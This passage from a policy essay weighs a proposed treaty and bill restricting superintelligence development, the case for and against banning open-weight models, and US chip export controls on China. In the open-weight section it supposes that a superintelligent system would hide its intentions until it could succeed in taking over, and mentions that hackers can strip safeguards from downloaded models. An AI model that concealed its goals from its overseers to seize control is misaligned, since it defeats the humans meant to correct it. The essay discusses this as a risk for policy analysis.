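The treaty has some weak points. Surprise inspections would need unanimous approval from a council that at first consists of the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own sites, though both would also use their own spies. The treaty would keep existing chips in monitored buildings, so a country that openly broke with it could start training soon afterwards. If countries destroyed the chips and the factories instead, a country that cheated might need a decade or more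 to rebuild them, but people would lose the use of today's AI. As a last resort, the treaty allows cyberattacks and military strikes on sites that are developing superintelligence. These might work against a small country, but using them against a nuclear power could start the kind of war that arms control is supposed to prevent.

### Open-weight models

If a government bans an open-weight model after its release, lawful companies will delete it, but everyone else can keep their copies. The second premise of the outlaw argument is therefore almost entirely true for models already on the internet. A ban can still prevent the release of better ones. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the best open-weight models have been about six months behind the best closed ones for several years. A worldwide ban on new releases would leave outlaws with models at roughly the level of the best open-weight ones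 already released, although they could still retrain those models and find better ways to use them.

As of August, the Trump administration had not asked for a full ban. American companies were still releasing such models in December, when Amazon unveiled Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion at a time. Storing all the parameters at one byte each would fill the memory of about 14 H100s, just under the treaty's limit of 16. So a criminal couldn't run Ergo on a laptop, but could rent enough chips or buy them for less than half a million dollars.

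The superintelligence bill could restrict large open-weight models without singling them out. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). Ergo would reach the bill's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations if Amazon trained it on about 30 trillion tokens, as many as some recent models have used. During the pause, nobody could legally modify a model above the threshold. Law-abiding businesses would have to stop adapting such models to their needs, while a hacker could remove the safeguards undetected.

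An Astral Codex Ten essay argues that AI safety campaigners should wait rather than press for a ban on open weights, and reports that most safety organisations have stayed neutral. Its reasoning is that governments dislike preparing for threats but react strongly once something happens. Criminals will probably carry out some expensive hacks before they can cause a catastrophe, and the first serious hacks would lead to a ban with far less political effort than campaigning for one now. The essay doesn't extend this reasoning to superintelligence, because a system clever enough to take over would hide its intentions until it could succeed.

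The essay concedes one weakness in this plan. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that nobody may attempt an attack between the time AI makes attacks twice as effective and the time it makes them a thousand times as effective. A ban that follows the first disaster also can't recall the model that helped cause it, so waiting is safe only if that model could not be used for something much worse.

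Open-weight models may also help secret builders. Astral Codex Ten argues that people who download a model can use it but can't turn it into a better one, because they lack the computing power of a large company. That limits secret projects as long as computing power is the main obstacle. But if the next advance depends mostly on ideas, and a downloaded model can help find them, each release makes a secret project a little easier.

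### Chip export controls and China

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most powerful AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. This is the closest real test of what happens when a government tries to cut off the supplies needed to build AI. But unlike under a ban, Chinese companies can still legally build and sell AI, so a company that can't buy chips from Nvidia may buy them from Huawei instead. That gives Huawei more sales and more reason to invest.

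Chinese spending on chipmaking did rise. In May 2024 the government set up a third national chip fund worth 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion, roughly as much as the first two combined. But the first fund dates from 2014, so China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. The controls probably made the effort more urgent, but how much is unknown.

People who think the controls made Chinese AI more efficient usually point to DeepSeek. It trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy the American rules, and put the cost of the final training run at under $6 million. Its engineers found ways around the slow connections between the chips, which they might not have done if they had had better chips. But American companies want to save money too, and costs were already falling quickly everywhere. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said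 in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips rather than money, which suggests the controls were holding it back even while it learned to cope with them.

The controls have also been leaky and inconsistent. H800s were legal to sell to China until October 2023, and American prosecutors have since charged several groups with smuggling better chips. In 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of another weakened chip, the H20, then allowed them again, and in December it agreed to let Nvidia sell the stronger H200. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind the American leaders. That gap might have been much wider if the controls had been strict, or narrower if there had been none.

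Members of Congress want to tighten the rules on chip exports. The bipartisan *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) went to a Senate committee in April. The data-centre moratorium bill would forbid exports of AI hardware to any country without comparable laws, which would give other governments a reason to pass them. Without such laws abroad, an American ban on building advanced AI would leave the market to foreign companies, which could then expect more sales. Under a treaty that included China, Huawei would lose the buyers who wanted its chips for forbidden training, and there would be much less reason for the extra investment that export controls encourage.
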